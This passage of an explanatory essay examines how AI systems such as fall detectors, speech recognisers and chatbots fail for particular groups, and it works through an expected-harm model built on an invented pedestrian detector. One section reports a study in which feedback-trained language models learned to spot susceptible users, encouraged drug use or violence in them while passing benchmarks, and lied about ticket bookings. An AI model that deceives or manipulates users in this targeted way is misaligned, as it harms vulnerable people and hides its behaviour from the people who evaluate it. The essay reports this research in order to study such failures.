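| Method | Simulated falls found | Real falls found | Real falls found after training on real falls |
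|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 99% | 37% | 89% |
| MiniRocket | 99% | 36% | 82% |
| WEASEL | 95% | 24% | 80% |
| QUANT | 94% | 48% | 80% |
| MrSQM | 97% | 67% | 68% |
| FallLM | 97% | 67% | 87% |

Mantis, the only pretrained model of the six, had the best overall score on simulated falls but found little more than a third of the real ones. The last column shows that the sensor readings contained enough information to do much better. Most methods needed only 28 to 56 real falls to come close to their best performance.

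The researchers designed FallLM as a simple method that is easy to inspect. When they trained it on simulations, each of its 20 strongest patterns for a fall included an impact above 2.5 g. When they trained it on real falls, some included impacts between 1.8 and 2.5 g, a range that also covers climbing stairs. This suggests a failure threshold along impact force, though the study doesn't report the share of falls missed at each force. The simulated and real data also came from different sensors, which may explain part of the drop.

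Better simulations might help. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector whose developers modelled their laboratory falls on the ways older people most often fall. It detected 8 of 10 real falls, with 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour. That is encouraging, but ten falls are too few to tell how well it detects the softest ones. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, still list soft falls as an unsolved problem for phones and smartwatches.

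The review *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* describes one study that reported 100% accuracy on 35 simulated falls and 70 other events. The studies in the review that involved people with dementia had more modest results.

### Speech after a stroke or with dementia

Age alone poorly predicts which older people a speech recogniser will misunderstand. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) used two versions of OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to a voice assistant. The average word error rate was about 12% for people with normal cognition, 14% for those with mild impairment and 32% for those with dementia. After the researchers accounted for cognitive status, age made no measurable difference to the error rate.

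Three groups are too few to establish that the apparent threshold between mild impairment and dementia is real. The researchers assigned people to the first two groups by a test score and to the third by a doctor's diagnosis, so the groups don't divide a single scale evenly. They also left out four people with the most severe impairment and two who had trouble saying the assistant's name, which is needed to activate it. The true rate for people with dementia is therefore probably higher.

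*The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), a collection of German recordings, shows a more gradual drop in accuracy. All three speech recognisers tested made more errors with mildly impaired speakers than with healthy ones, and more still with speakers who had dementia. Some of the German tasks required people to find their own words, which may reveal mild impairment that reading aloud conceals.

Results also varied by task within the American study. People with dementia had the most trouble with commands that control devices, such as turning on a light, and did about as well as the others when setting reminders. Many device commands are only a few words long, so the recogniser has little context to help it identify an unclear word. Short items probably caused the same difficulty with schoolchildren. The larger version of Whisper made fewer errors for everyone, with the biggest reduction for people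 with dementia. Both versions were small enough to run on a laptop, and current large systems probably do better.

The evidence shows that speech recognition makes more errors for people with more severe aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services on interviews with 321 people who had aphasia and 216 who did not. The average error rate was 7% for people without aphasia and 12% for those with anomic aphasia, the mildest type. It was 16%, 18% and 22% for three intermediate types and 31% for global aphasia, the most severe. The last increase is the largest, but it is based on only 12 speakers.

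An average over everyone with aphasia hides most of this range and can lead a buyer to the wrong product. Whisper came third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the ranking has probably changed. People with aphasia are still vulnerable to recognition errors because the condition often impairs writing and typing as well, which may leave them no other way to enter the words.

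The largest drop is for people with dysarthria, where nervous system damage weakens control of the speech muscles. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial systems. The leading ones got 1% to 2% of words wrong when the speaker's dysarthria was mild. When it was severe, every system got more than 51% wrong. The test had only eight speakers, two of them with mild dysarthria. All eight had cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease (ALS), not the usual illnesses of old age. The drop is large, but its steepness can't be measured because "mild" and "severe" are labels without units.

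Changes that improve transcription of severe dysarthria can worsen it for milder cases. When Alsayegh and Masood instructed GPT-4o to transcribe word for word, its error rate on severe dysarthria fell from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped drifting into other languages. Similar instructions made Gemini 2.5 Pro less accurate on milder dysarthria.

Automatic dementia screening can be least accurate for people with the mildest symptoms. *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (2025) describes a system that uses Whisper to transcribe a spoken memory and attention test, then scores it. The scores could look good across all patients, but they were less accurate among people with mild impairment or none. Early screening matters for this group, since advanced dementia is fairly easy to recognise. The study measured accuracy by correlation, which tends to shrink in any group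 whose members have similar scores, so part of the drop may be a statistical effect. But the study also found that the drop was related to transcription errors.

### Sentences nobody said

Word error rate counts all wrong words equally, though some do far more harm than others. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied hallucinations, which are transcribed phrases or sentences that nobody said. Whisper added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller to one speaker's account of a father and a cat in need of rescue. A reader of a medical record or court transcript could easily mistake such a sentence for the speaker's own words.

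Researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in the spring of 2023 and found hallucinations in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers. They judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful because the text contained violence, false claims about people or an invented source of authority, such as a website. They looked for text that changed between two runs, so they missed any hallucination that came out the same both times.

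The proposed attribute is the share of a recording in which nobody speaks. It averaged 41% for people with aphasia, who pause more, and 15% for people without it. In the statistical model, moving from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of a hallucination by only about 28%, so the risk rises slowly with silence over this range.

It may become much steeper as speech disappears. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper on sounds that contained no speech. The large version invented text for 87% of them, and a small version for 73%. Adjusting the model's internal activity reduced the large version's rate to 27% but slightly increased errors on real speech. The two studies used different recordings and identified hallucinations differently, so their figures can't be joined into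 one curve.

Updates to Whisper have reduced hallucinations, though perhaps less for people with aphasia than for other speakers. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that had produced hallucinations that spring. Whisper still invented text for 9 of the 92 from people with aphasia and 3 of the 95 from other speakers. With only 12 cases in total, this threefold difference could be chance. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which describes a modified version of Whisper, reports no harmful hallucinations on the same set of recordings, only repeated phrases in 10 of them.

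Five competing services produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 recordings. But the researchers had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favors the competitors, which might invent text on other recordings.

### Languages with little training text

For speakers of minority languages, the attribute is the amount of text or recorded speech in their language in the model's training data. This amount varies so widely between languages that a plot of accuracy against it needs a logarithmic scale. Unlike height, it is the same for everyone who uses the language, apart from differences of dialect and script, so a threshold would usually fall between languages rather than within one. Anyone who tests an affected language should find the drop quickly, but a developer who tests only the larger languages will miss it.

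The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much training text it has. Cohn and colleagues cite Cantonese as a language with few training resources, though tens of millions of people speak it. They suggest that speaking such a language could add to the difficulties older people already have with voice assistants, but they tested only English.

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin et al., 2023) compared language models' answers to health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi and found worse answers outside English. We can't use this difference between groups to locate a threshold among languages with far less text, because all four languages tested have hundreds of millions of speakers. The models tested are now obsolete, so the study also doesn't show how much of the gap newer models have closed.

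Training speech recognisers in many languages may also help them with impaired speech. Of the three tested on the German dementia recordings, OWSM deteriorated most on the tasks that produced short, hesitant answers. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* attributes Whisper's greater robustness to its larger multilingual training data. The recognisers differ in other ways, and German is a well-resourced language, so this is weak evidence about small languages. If the explanation is right, though, a person with dementia who speaks a poorly supported language would face a larger drop than tests of dementia or language alone would suggest.

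### People in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups partly overlap. Based on roughly 800 million weekly users, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the first group at about 1.2 million people and the second at about 560,000.

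If the chatbot responded badly to 1% of the first group, it would affect 12,000 people each week, but the success rate over all users would fall by 0.0015 percentage points.

OpenAI therefore tests its models separately on conversations of this kind. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. On a similar test for psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the 9% failure rate on the self-harm test is not an estimate of how often the chatbot fails people in crisis. The company also estimates that undesired responses to self-harm conversations in actual use fell by 65%, but it does not publish the original rate.

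These are OpenAI's own definitions and measurements, and they are more than a year old. The clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score also depends on whose judgement the grading follows. The scores aren't broken down by language. If 1% of the test conversations were in poorly supported languages and the model behaved well in only 40% of those, the overall score would fall from 91% to about 90.5%.

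The results compare versions of a model and don't trace a failure curve. Such a curve could be plotted against the length of the conversation or how openly someone expresses distress. OpenAI reports that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty, and that safety held up better as conversations went on than it did in earlier models. An explicit plan is easier to recognise than a vague remark about being a burden, so a test made up mostly of explicit statements could miss a drop in performance among people who only hint at their distress.

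Children who ask about a crisis belong to two vulnerable groups. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tested the AI features of Google Search with accounts set up for users aged 11 and 15. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches and rated the features an "unacceptable risk" for children. The AI often responded inappropriately to prompts about a mental health crisis, and in one case it recommended an outdated crisis line.

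Google replied that many of the prompts were "ambiguous and contrived" and did not reflect how people normally use Search. This objection somewhat weakens any estimate of how often such failures happen, and it also applies to OpenAI's deliberately difficult conversations. It matters less for the finding that they can happen, since people in a crisis may well write ambiguously. Bonggolto gives no failure rate and no comparison with adult accounts, so the test doesn't show that the AI treats children worse than adults.

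### Attributes the system cannot see

Researchers could try a separate cut-off for children's chest X-rays because hospitals record their patients' ages. A chatbot's developer has no record of who is suicidal, so the system has to infer it from users' messages. This is difficult because few messages come from suicidal people.

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it will flag 450 correctly and about 10,000 incorrectly, so only one alert in 23 will be correct. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find more unsafe conversations.

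A cautious response to every flagged message would therefore mostly affect people who are not in crisis. Offering a helpline number would barely inconvenience them, but ending the conversation or calling the police could do them real harm.

Sometimes a developer can measure a substitute for the hidden attribute. For example, software can calculate how much of a recording is silent, even though the recording does not reveal whether the speaker has aphasia. Cohn and colleagues found that quieter speech and less steady loudness were associated with more recognition errors. They propose that users read a few phrases aloud during setup, and again from time to time, so that the recogniser can adapt to each voice as it changes.

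Such substitutes work better for groups than for individual cases. Among recordings from people with aphasia, those with hallucinations were 42.4% silent on average and those without were 40.6%. A rule based on silence alone would therefore flag many recordings without hallucinations and miss many hallucinations.

An attribute can also be hidden because every individual case looks normal. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) considers a medical model trained on people of all ages but then used mainly on older patients. Suppose the model is wrong about 2% of younger patients and 10% of older ones. Its error rate would be 2.8% in a validation test where 10% of the patients were older, but 7.6% at a clinic where 70% are older.

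A common safeguard checks whether each new case resembles the training data. It would flag nothing here, because the training data included plenty of 80-year-olds. Koch and colleagues found that statistical tests on whole groups of cases could detect the change in the mix of patients, in artificial data and in images of tissue. A hospital can use such a test to learn that the published error rate no longer applies, but not to identify which patients the model is wrong about.

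### When the model can see what its testers cannot

A model can also pick up an attribute that its developers never meant it to use. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on its customers' thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, the model played a therapist to users who described temptations such as drug use or violence. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a small minority rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in.

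A model that treated everyone alike would lose approval from one group or the other. The model could earn the most approval by working out which kind of user was present and responding accordingly, and it learned to do this even when only 2% of users belonged to the susceptible minority. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. In one pair of examples with almost identical situations, changing only the description of the user's character changed the response.

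Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as it had before training. The benchmarks contained no users with the cues it had learned to respond to.

Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of it in some runs, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a separate setting, where the model was supposed to book tickets and the booking tool failed, the model switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

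The researchers simulated all the users and wrote the difference between the two kinds into their descriptions. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, though the effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. Real users give weaker and more varied cues. The main model was small by current standards, but larger models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour when all users were susceptible. The experiment compares two sharply different kinds of user, so it can't show how susceptible someone would have to be before the model's behaviour changed.

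The failures of fall detectors and speech recognisers come from too little suitable training data, and more data from the affected group usually reduces them, but in this experiment feedback from that group caused the failure. Williams and colleagues conclude that a developer may have to inspect conversations like those the model was trained on, because other test conversations can lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

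## Estimating expected harm when the threshold is uncertain

Many product-safety standards go back to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). The European Union's AI Act defines risk in much the same way but does not specify how to combine the two, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The simplest method they describe is to multiply the probability of each harm by its severity and add up the results, which gives the expected harm. If a system has a failure threshold, this total depends on how many members of the group fall on the wrong side of it, so an error in locating the threshold causes an error in the estimate of harm.

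### From the failure curve to expected harm

Suppose members of a group encounter a system *n* times a year. The system fails a person with attribute value *x*, such as a height in centimetres, with probability *q*(*x*), and a failure does harm *s*(*x*). The curve *f*(*x*) is the distribution of *x* over the group's encounters. The expected harm in a year is

*H* = *n* ∫ *q*(*x*) *s*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*

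Expected harm is exposure times the average product of failure probability and severity. Common values of *x* count for more in this average than rare ones.

The formula becomes simpler if the failure curve is a single step and all failures within the group are equally severe. Let the failure probability be *q*₁ below the threshold *t* and *q*₀ above it, let *s* be the severity, and let *F*(*t*) be the share of the group's encounters that involve someone below *t*. Then

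*H*(*t*) = *n s* [*q*₀ + (*q*₁ − *q*₀) *F*(*t*)]

Everyone in the group faces at least the background risk *q*₀, and people below the threshold face an additional risk of *q*₁ − *q*₀.

The toddlers who encounter the invented pedestrian detector have an average height of 88 cm, with a standard deviation of 8 cm. For this group, *n* is 20,000, *q*₁ is 20% and *q*₀ is 0.1%. If *s* is 1, *H* is the number of failures, which is 20 + 3,980 × *F*(*t*).

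| Threshold *t* | Toddlers below *t* | Failures with toddlers a year | Overall success | Toddlers' share of harm at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 16% | 650 | 99.8% | 77% |
| 88 cm | 50% | 2,010 | 99.7% | 91% |
| 96 cm | 84% | 3,370 | 99.6% | 95% |

Moving the threshold by 16 cm multiplies the toddlers' failures by five but changes the overall success rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. The last column assumes that a failure with a toddler does five times as much damage as a failure with anyone else, before any ethical weighting. Under this assumption, with the threshold at 88 cm, 2% of the encounters account for about 91% of the harm.

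The slope of *H*(*t*) is the extra harm for each centimetre by which the threshold rises:

d*H*/d*t* = *n s* (*q*₁ − *q*₀) *f*(*t*)

About 5% of the toddlers' encounters fall in the single centimetre around the mean height, so the slope there is 20,000 × 0.199 × 0.05, or about 200 failures per centimetre. At 80 cm or 96 cm it is about 120. The slope also depends on how similar the members of the group are. If the toddlers' heights had a standard deviation of 4 cm instead of 8 cm, as they might in a nursery class of children of nearly the same age, the slope at the mean would be about 400 failures per centimetre.

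### When testers know the threshold only roughly

Suppose testers estimate the threshold at 80 cm and describe their uncertainty by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 cm. Entering 80 cm in the formula gives 650 failures. But the expected number, averaged over the possible thresholds, is about 970.

The expected number is higher because errors in the two directions don't cancel. If the threshold is really at 72 cm, the detector fails on toddlers about 110 times a year, which is 540 fewer than at 80 cm. If it is really at 88 cm, there are 2,010 failures, or 1,360 more. The increase is larger because more toddlers are just above 80 cm than just below it. When the best estimate is above the group's mean height, more toddlers are just below it than just above it. At 96 cm, an error of 8 cm upwards adds only 540 failures, while an error of 8 cm downwards removes 1,360, so allowing for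 the uncertainty lowers the expected number from 3,370 to about 3,050.

If the toddlers' heights and the uncertainty in the threshold both follow bell curves, the expected number of failures is exactly what it would be if the testers knew the threshold and the heights had a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), where σ is the actual standard deviation of the heights and τ is that of the threshold estimate. Here both are 8 cm, so the combined standard deviation is 11.3 cm, which raises the calculated share of toddlers below 80 cm from 16% to 24%.

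| Best estimate of *t* | Expected failures if exact | With a standard deviation of 4 cm | With a standard deviation of 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 21 | 23 | 47 |
| 80 cm | 650 | 760 | 970 |
| 88 cm | 2,010 | 2,010 | 2,010 |
| 96 cm | 3,370 | 3,260 | 3,050 |

Uncertainty about the threshold changes the expected harm most, in relative terms, where the threshold seems safest. At 60 cm, accounting for this uncertainty more than doubles the expected number harmed, because the estimate can be badly wrong only if the threshold is higher than it seems.

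The expected number is an average over very different possibilities, so a report that gives only that number leaves out how much the harm could vary. With a best estimate of 80 cm and a standard deviation of 8 cm, there is a 90% chance that the yearly number of failures is between about 36 and 2,970, and a one in six chance that it is above 2,010. If the best estimate is 88 cm, the uncertainty doesn't change the expected number, but every figure between 20 and 4,000 is equally likely.

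Uncertainty about the other inputs is easier to handle, because *H* rises linearly with each of them. If testers think *q*₁ is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, they can enter 20% and get the correct expected harm. This works only if the errors in the inputs are unrelated. If rain both raises the threshold and makes the detector worse below it, using separate averages for *t* and *q*₁ will underestimate the expected harm.

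*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends using such a model to find which uncertain input matters most, so that testers know what to measure next. With the threshold at 80 cm, raising *q*₁ from 10% to 30% roughly triples the number of failures, from about 330 to 970. Moving the threshold across its plausible range changes the number of failures by a factor of about 80. The testers should therefore spend their next day locating the threshold.

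### Toxicology, reliability and earthquake engineering

Three older fields average a failure curve over a distribution in the same way.

| Field | Attribute | Failure curve | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | Dose of a chemical | Share of people whom that dose would harm | Doses people receive |
| Reliability engineering | Stress on a component | Probability that the component is too weak for that stress | Stresses in use |
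| Earthquake engineering | Strength of ground shaking | Probability that a structure fails (its fragility curve) | How often each strength of shaking occurs |
| AI system with a threshold | Height, age, share of silence | Probability that the system fails | The group's encounters |

Toxicologists assume that a chemical harms a person only above a threshold dose, which varies from person to person. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) averages the distribution of these thresholds over the doses people receive. If thresholds and doses both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and a person's dose is unrelated to their threshold, the two spreads combine exactly as σ and τ did above.

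Price and colleagues used this model to compare five hypothetical toxicity-testing methods and work out when a more precise test is worth paying for. When regulators only had to decide whether a risk was acceptable, making the test five times cheaper or faster could be worth more than reducing its uncertainty fivefold. Precision became about as valuable as cost and speed when regulators had to distinguish small differences in risk. The same is probably true for AI systems. A rough estimate of the threshold may be enough to decide to keep a detector away from nurseries, but not to choose between two detectors whose thresholds are 3 cm apart.

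In reliability engineering, a component fails when the stress on it exceeds its strength. *Statistical Inference for Reliability from Stress-Strength Relationships* (Reiser and Guttman, 1984) gives an example from earlier work in which strength averages 170,000 pounds per square inch, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and stress averages 144,500, with a standard deviation of 8,900. These figures imply a failure probability of about 0.6%, but with 32 measurements of each quantity, the data were compatible with a probability of up to 1.8% at 90% confidence. When Reiser and Guttman simulated samples of ten with a true failure probability of 1%, the usual estimate had a typical error of 1.7 percentage points. Tests of an AI system on a small group also provide few measurements, so estimates of its failure probability are imprecise for the same reason.

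Earthquake engineers separate two reasons why they can't predict whether a structure will fail (Salmon and Whittaker 2015, *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragility Analysis*). One is *randomness*, which makes one earthquake more damaging than another of equal strength. The other is *uncertainty* about the structure's median capacity, the shaking at which it has an even chance of failing. To calculate average risk, engineers combine the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They also calculate the shaking at which they are 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 5%. In the paper's sample curve, this is about half the median capacity.

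This distinction is useful for AI systems too. The figure of 970 failures came from a sharp threshold whose position the testers knew only to within a standard deviation of 8 cm. A detector whose performance declined gradually around 80 cm, along a curve with a spread of 8 cm that the testers knew exactly, would also have 970 expected failures. It would fail close to 970 times every year, whereas the detector with the sharp threshold might fail 36 times or 2,970 times, depending on where the threshold is. Further tests could settle which figure is right for the sharp threshold, but would only confirm the 970 for the gradual decline.

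A structure can also fail in more than one way. Salmon and Whittaker simulated a component that fails if either of two parts gives way, such as a battery rack with an anchorage and a supporting column. Engineers often calculate the risk from the weaker part alone. When the capacities of the two parts differed by 5% and were only weakly correlated, this method gave 76% of the true probability of failure. It gave 91% when they were strongly correlated, and 98% or more when one part was much weaker than the other. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017) wrote a report for the US nuclear regulator on how to analyse such correlations more carefully.

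A detector can miss a toddler because the child is small or because a parked car hides most of the child's body. If both causes are common and rarely occur together, an estimate of expected harm based on height alone will be too low.

Work in older fields also shows the risk of assuming a curve's shape. Earthquake engineers usually assume that fragility curves are lognormal, which means they have the S-shape of a cumulative bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Mai, Konakli and Sudret (2017), in *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations*, tested this assumption on a simulated three-storey steel frame by also calculating curves without assuming a shape. The accuracy of the lognormal curves depended most on how they were fitted. There is even less reason to trust a standard shape for AI systems, since a face-recognition camera that crops the heads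 of tall people has a failure curve that rises with height.

Two other features of human bodies and buildings don't carry over to AI detectors. Bodies and steel frames change slowly, so old measurements stay useful, whereas a software update can change a detector's threshold overnight. People and buildings also have different breaking points, which spreads the risk, but every vehicle with the same detector has the same threshold, so an error in the developer's estimate applies to all of them.

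### A smooth curve can hide a sharp threshold

Toxicologists disagree about how risk behaves at very low doses. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* argues that because people's thresholds vary so widely, the risk to a population rises in a straight line from low doses. If so, a single "safe" limit understates the harm, especially to children, whose developing bodies may be more sensitive. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* rejects the straight line as a general rule but also attributes the shape of the population's dose-response curve to differences between individuals. Both papers agree, as does *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, that this curve can be smooth even if every individual has a sharp threshold.

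The same thing happens when testers plot an AI system's failures against the wrong attribute. Suppose the detector's threshold is exactly 88 cm, but the testers record only age, and the heights of children of the same age have a standard deviation of 4 cm. The failure rate is 16.8% at the age when children average 84 cm, 10% when they average 88 cm, and 3.3% when they average 92 cm. The testers would see a gentle decline over roughly a year of growth and might conclude that there is no threshold.

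This mistake doesn't change the expected harm to toddlers as a whole, provided the mix of ages and heights stays the same. It matters for individuals, because a small three-year-old may face a risk of 20% while the chart shows 3%. AI developers are better placed than toxicologists to avoid the mistake, because they can test people on both sides of a suspected threshold instead of extrapolating from high doses to low ones.

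### Exposure after release

Before release, a developer has to guess how many people will use or encounter a system, and better figures may not exist afterwards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that data on the use of AI systems are rarely public, so analysts have to combine partial sources. For example, to estimate how many people encounter voice-cloning scams, they could multiply the number of people in each age group by that group's rate of exposure to scams in a survey.

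Failures can increase because exposure changes, even when the system stays the same. Suppose the operator of the invented detector moves vehicles from main roads to residential streets, and toddlers' share of the million encounters rises from 2% to 6%. With the threshold at 88 cm, failures with toddlers triple to 6,030 a year. Failures can also increase without more encounters. If the toddlers in a new area are younger and average 84 cm instead of 88 cm, 20,000 encounters lead to about 2,770 failures, up from 2,010. An analyst who sees only the rising incident count can't tell these changes from a fault in a new software version.

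A yearly average can also be misleading if exposure rises suddenly. Banking regulators count part of a customer's unused credit as exposure, because customers tend to draw on it when they are in trouble. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, whose unused permissions may become active during an attack. A chatbot developer could similarly allow for a disaster, after which far more users than usual might be in crisis.

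The unit of exposure affects how large a risk appears. Gasiola and colleagues note that the probability of harm can be tiny for one interaction but large over a year of them. A toddler below the detector's threshold has a 20% chance of being missed in one encounter. Over ten encounters, the chance of at least one miss is 89% if the encounters are independent. Because the AI Act lets companies assess many of their own systems, Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever definition makes the risk look smallest. They recommend asking for estimates under several definitions.

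### Severity that varies within the group

The short formula uses one severity for the whole group. That works if severity is unrelated to the attribute, but a feature that makes a person hard for the system to handle may also make them easier to hurt. Suppose severity still averages 5 across all toddlers, but is 7 for those below 88 cm and 3 for those above. Almost all the failures involve the shorter toddlers, so the total harm is about 14,000. Using the average severity gives 10,050.

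The cases a system misses can also be less severe than average. The soft falls that wearable detectors tend to miss usually cause less injury on impact than hard ones, so using an average severity might overstate the harm from the misses. It might not if the analyst also counts the hours someone may lie on the floor without help.

Toxicologists distinguish the size of an effect from how much it matters to the person. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (2015), Chiu and Slob give the example of a 5% fall in the share of red cells in the blood, which may harm someone with anaemia but not a healthy person. They also point out that a higher dose increases both the number of people affected and the severity of the effects. Similarly, as a speaker's voice weakens, a speech recogniser's mistakes might become both more frequent and more serious,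 going from a misspelt name to an invented sentence.

Chiu and Slob therefore ask analysts to state both the size of effect they want to prevent and the share of people in whom they would tolerate it. The developer of a speech recogniser might aim for fewer than 1% of speakers to have a transcript that changes a medication or dose. This target is easier to test than one for average severity, which could combine many trivial errors with a few dangerous ones.

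### When people catch the failure

Not every failure leads to harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, divides expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure causes harm, and the severity of that harm. A person who notices and corrects the failure reduces the second probability. Nobody has yet tested the method in practice.

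*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* treats recovery as the probability that someone detects the problem in time, multiplied by the probability that they can then correct it. Both may be lower for vulnerable people. Suppose a safety driver notices 90% of the detector's misses in time when the person is an adult or older child, but only 60% when it is a toddler, because toddlers are harder for the driver to see too. After noticing a miss in time, the driver avoids a collision 80% of the time for both groups. Uncorrected failures fall from 2,990 to about 1,320, but the toddlers' share of them rises from 67% to 79%. An analyst who applied one recovery rate to everybody would miss this increase.

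If one safeguard fails in 10% of cases and another in 20%, Srivastava points out that without evidence of independence, both could fail together in anywhere between 0 and 10% of cases. Multiplying the two rates to get 2% assumes that the failures are independent. If the safeguards are a camera and a driver, darkness that hides a child from one also hides the child from the other, so the true figure could well be closer to 10%.

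Srivastava would not count human oversight as reducing harm until someone has measured how well it works, by planting errors among normal cases and counting how many the reviewers catch at a realistic workload. In a hypothetical test, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. Comparing those rates directly gives a 96% reduction in harm, but after allowing for the small numbers, Srivastava claims only 59%. Applying this method to a vulnerable group would require testing on cases from that group, since a reviewer who catches errors in adults' X-rays may not catch them in infants'.

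### Failures that cluster

Expected harm is a sum, so it stays the same whether failures are spread evenly or happen together. If failures to detect toddlers were independent, the yearly number of failures with a threshold of 88 cm would nearly always be between 1,930 and 2,090. An error of one centimetre in the estimated threshold changes the number by about 200, which is more than the width of that range. More encounters won't average out the error, because every vehicle has the same detector.

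For this reason, Srivastava recommends a separate estimate of the *stressed loss*, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, for any system that could do serious harm. The analyst doesn't need to know the scenario's probability. For the detector, the scenario might be a faulty update that raises the threshold to 116 cm in every vehicle for a week. If encounters are spread evenly over the year, there would be about 77 failures with toddlers that week instead of the usual 39. The yearly total would rise by only 2%, but a single town or hospital might struggle to cope with its share.

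Failures can also cluster on the same people. Suppose the 10,000 encounters with toddlers below 88 cm involve 1,000 children, each of whom meets the system ten times. If the system misses each child at random in 20% of encounters, it will fail about 2,000 times, and about 890 children will experience at least one failure. If it instead misses the same 200 children every time, perhaps because of their clothing or the way they move, it will also fail 2,000 times, but the other 800 children will experience no failures.

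Biologists face the same question when they model how animals die from poison. One theory is that each animal has its own tolerance and dies once the dose exceeds it, and another is that all animals share a threshold above which death is a matter of chance. In *Modelling survival*, Ashauer, Albert and colleagues (2016) report that the two theories often fit the data equally well. In their experiments with a freshwater shrimp and four pesticides, the chance model fitted the original four-day tests better, but most predictions for longer tests with changing exposure were more accurate under the individual-tolerance model.

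Biologists can't repeat a lethal test on the same animal, but testers of AI systems can usually repeat a test on the same subject. Filming each child on ten occasions, without putting any child in front of a moving vehicle, would show whether the detector always misses the same children. A test with one image of each child could not show this, however many children took part.

### Harm compared with what?

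The calculations so far count every failure as harm that the system causes, but some of the same people would have been harmed without it. Srivastava defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss in a stated baseline, and notes that it can be negative, meaning the system prevents more harm than it causes.

Suppose the detector replaces human drivers who fail to notice 2% of toddlers and 0.4% of everyone else. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

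| | Human drivers | Detector (*t* = 88 cm) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with toddlers | 400 | 2,010 | +1,610 |
| Failures with everyone else | 3,920 | 980 | −2,940 |
| All failures | 4,320 | 2,990 | −1,330 |
| Harm, if failures with toddlers have severity 5 | 5,920 | 11,030 | +5,110 |

The detector has 31% fewer failures than the drivers but does 86% more harm. It does more harm than the drivers only if the severity for toddlers is above about 1.8, so a modest disagreement about severity could decide whether the detector looks like an improvement. The change in total failures also doesn't show that the detector is five times as likely as the drivers to miss a toddler.

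The right baseline depends on the decision. Comparing the detector with human drivers helps in deciding whether to use it at all. Comparing it with the same detector at a failure rate of 0.1% for everyone shows how much harm the developer could prevent by repairing the threshold. The repair would avoid 1,990 of the 2,010 failures with toddlers. Comparing it with the previous software version helps an operator decide whether to install an update, but can make a dangerous system look good if the previous version was worse.

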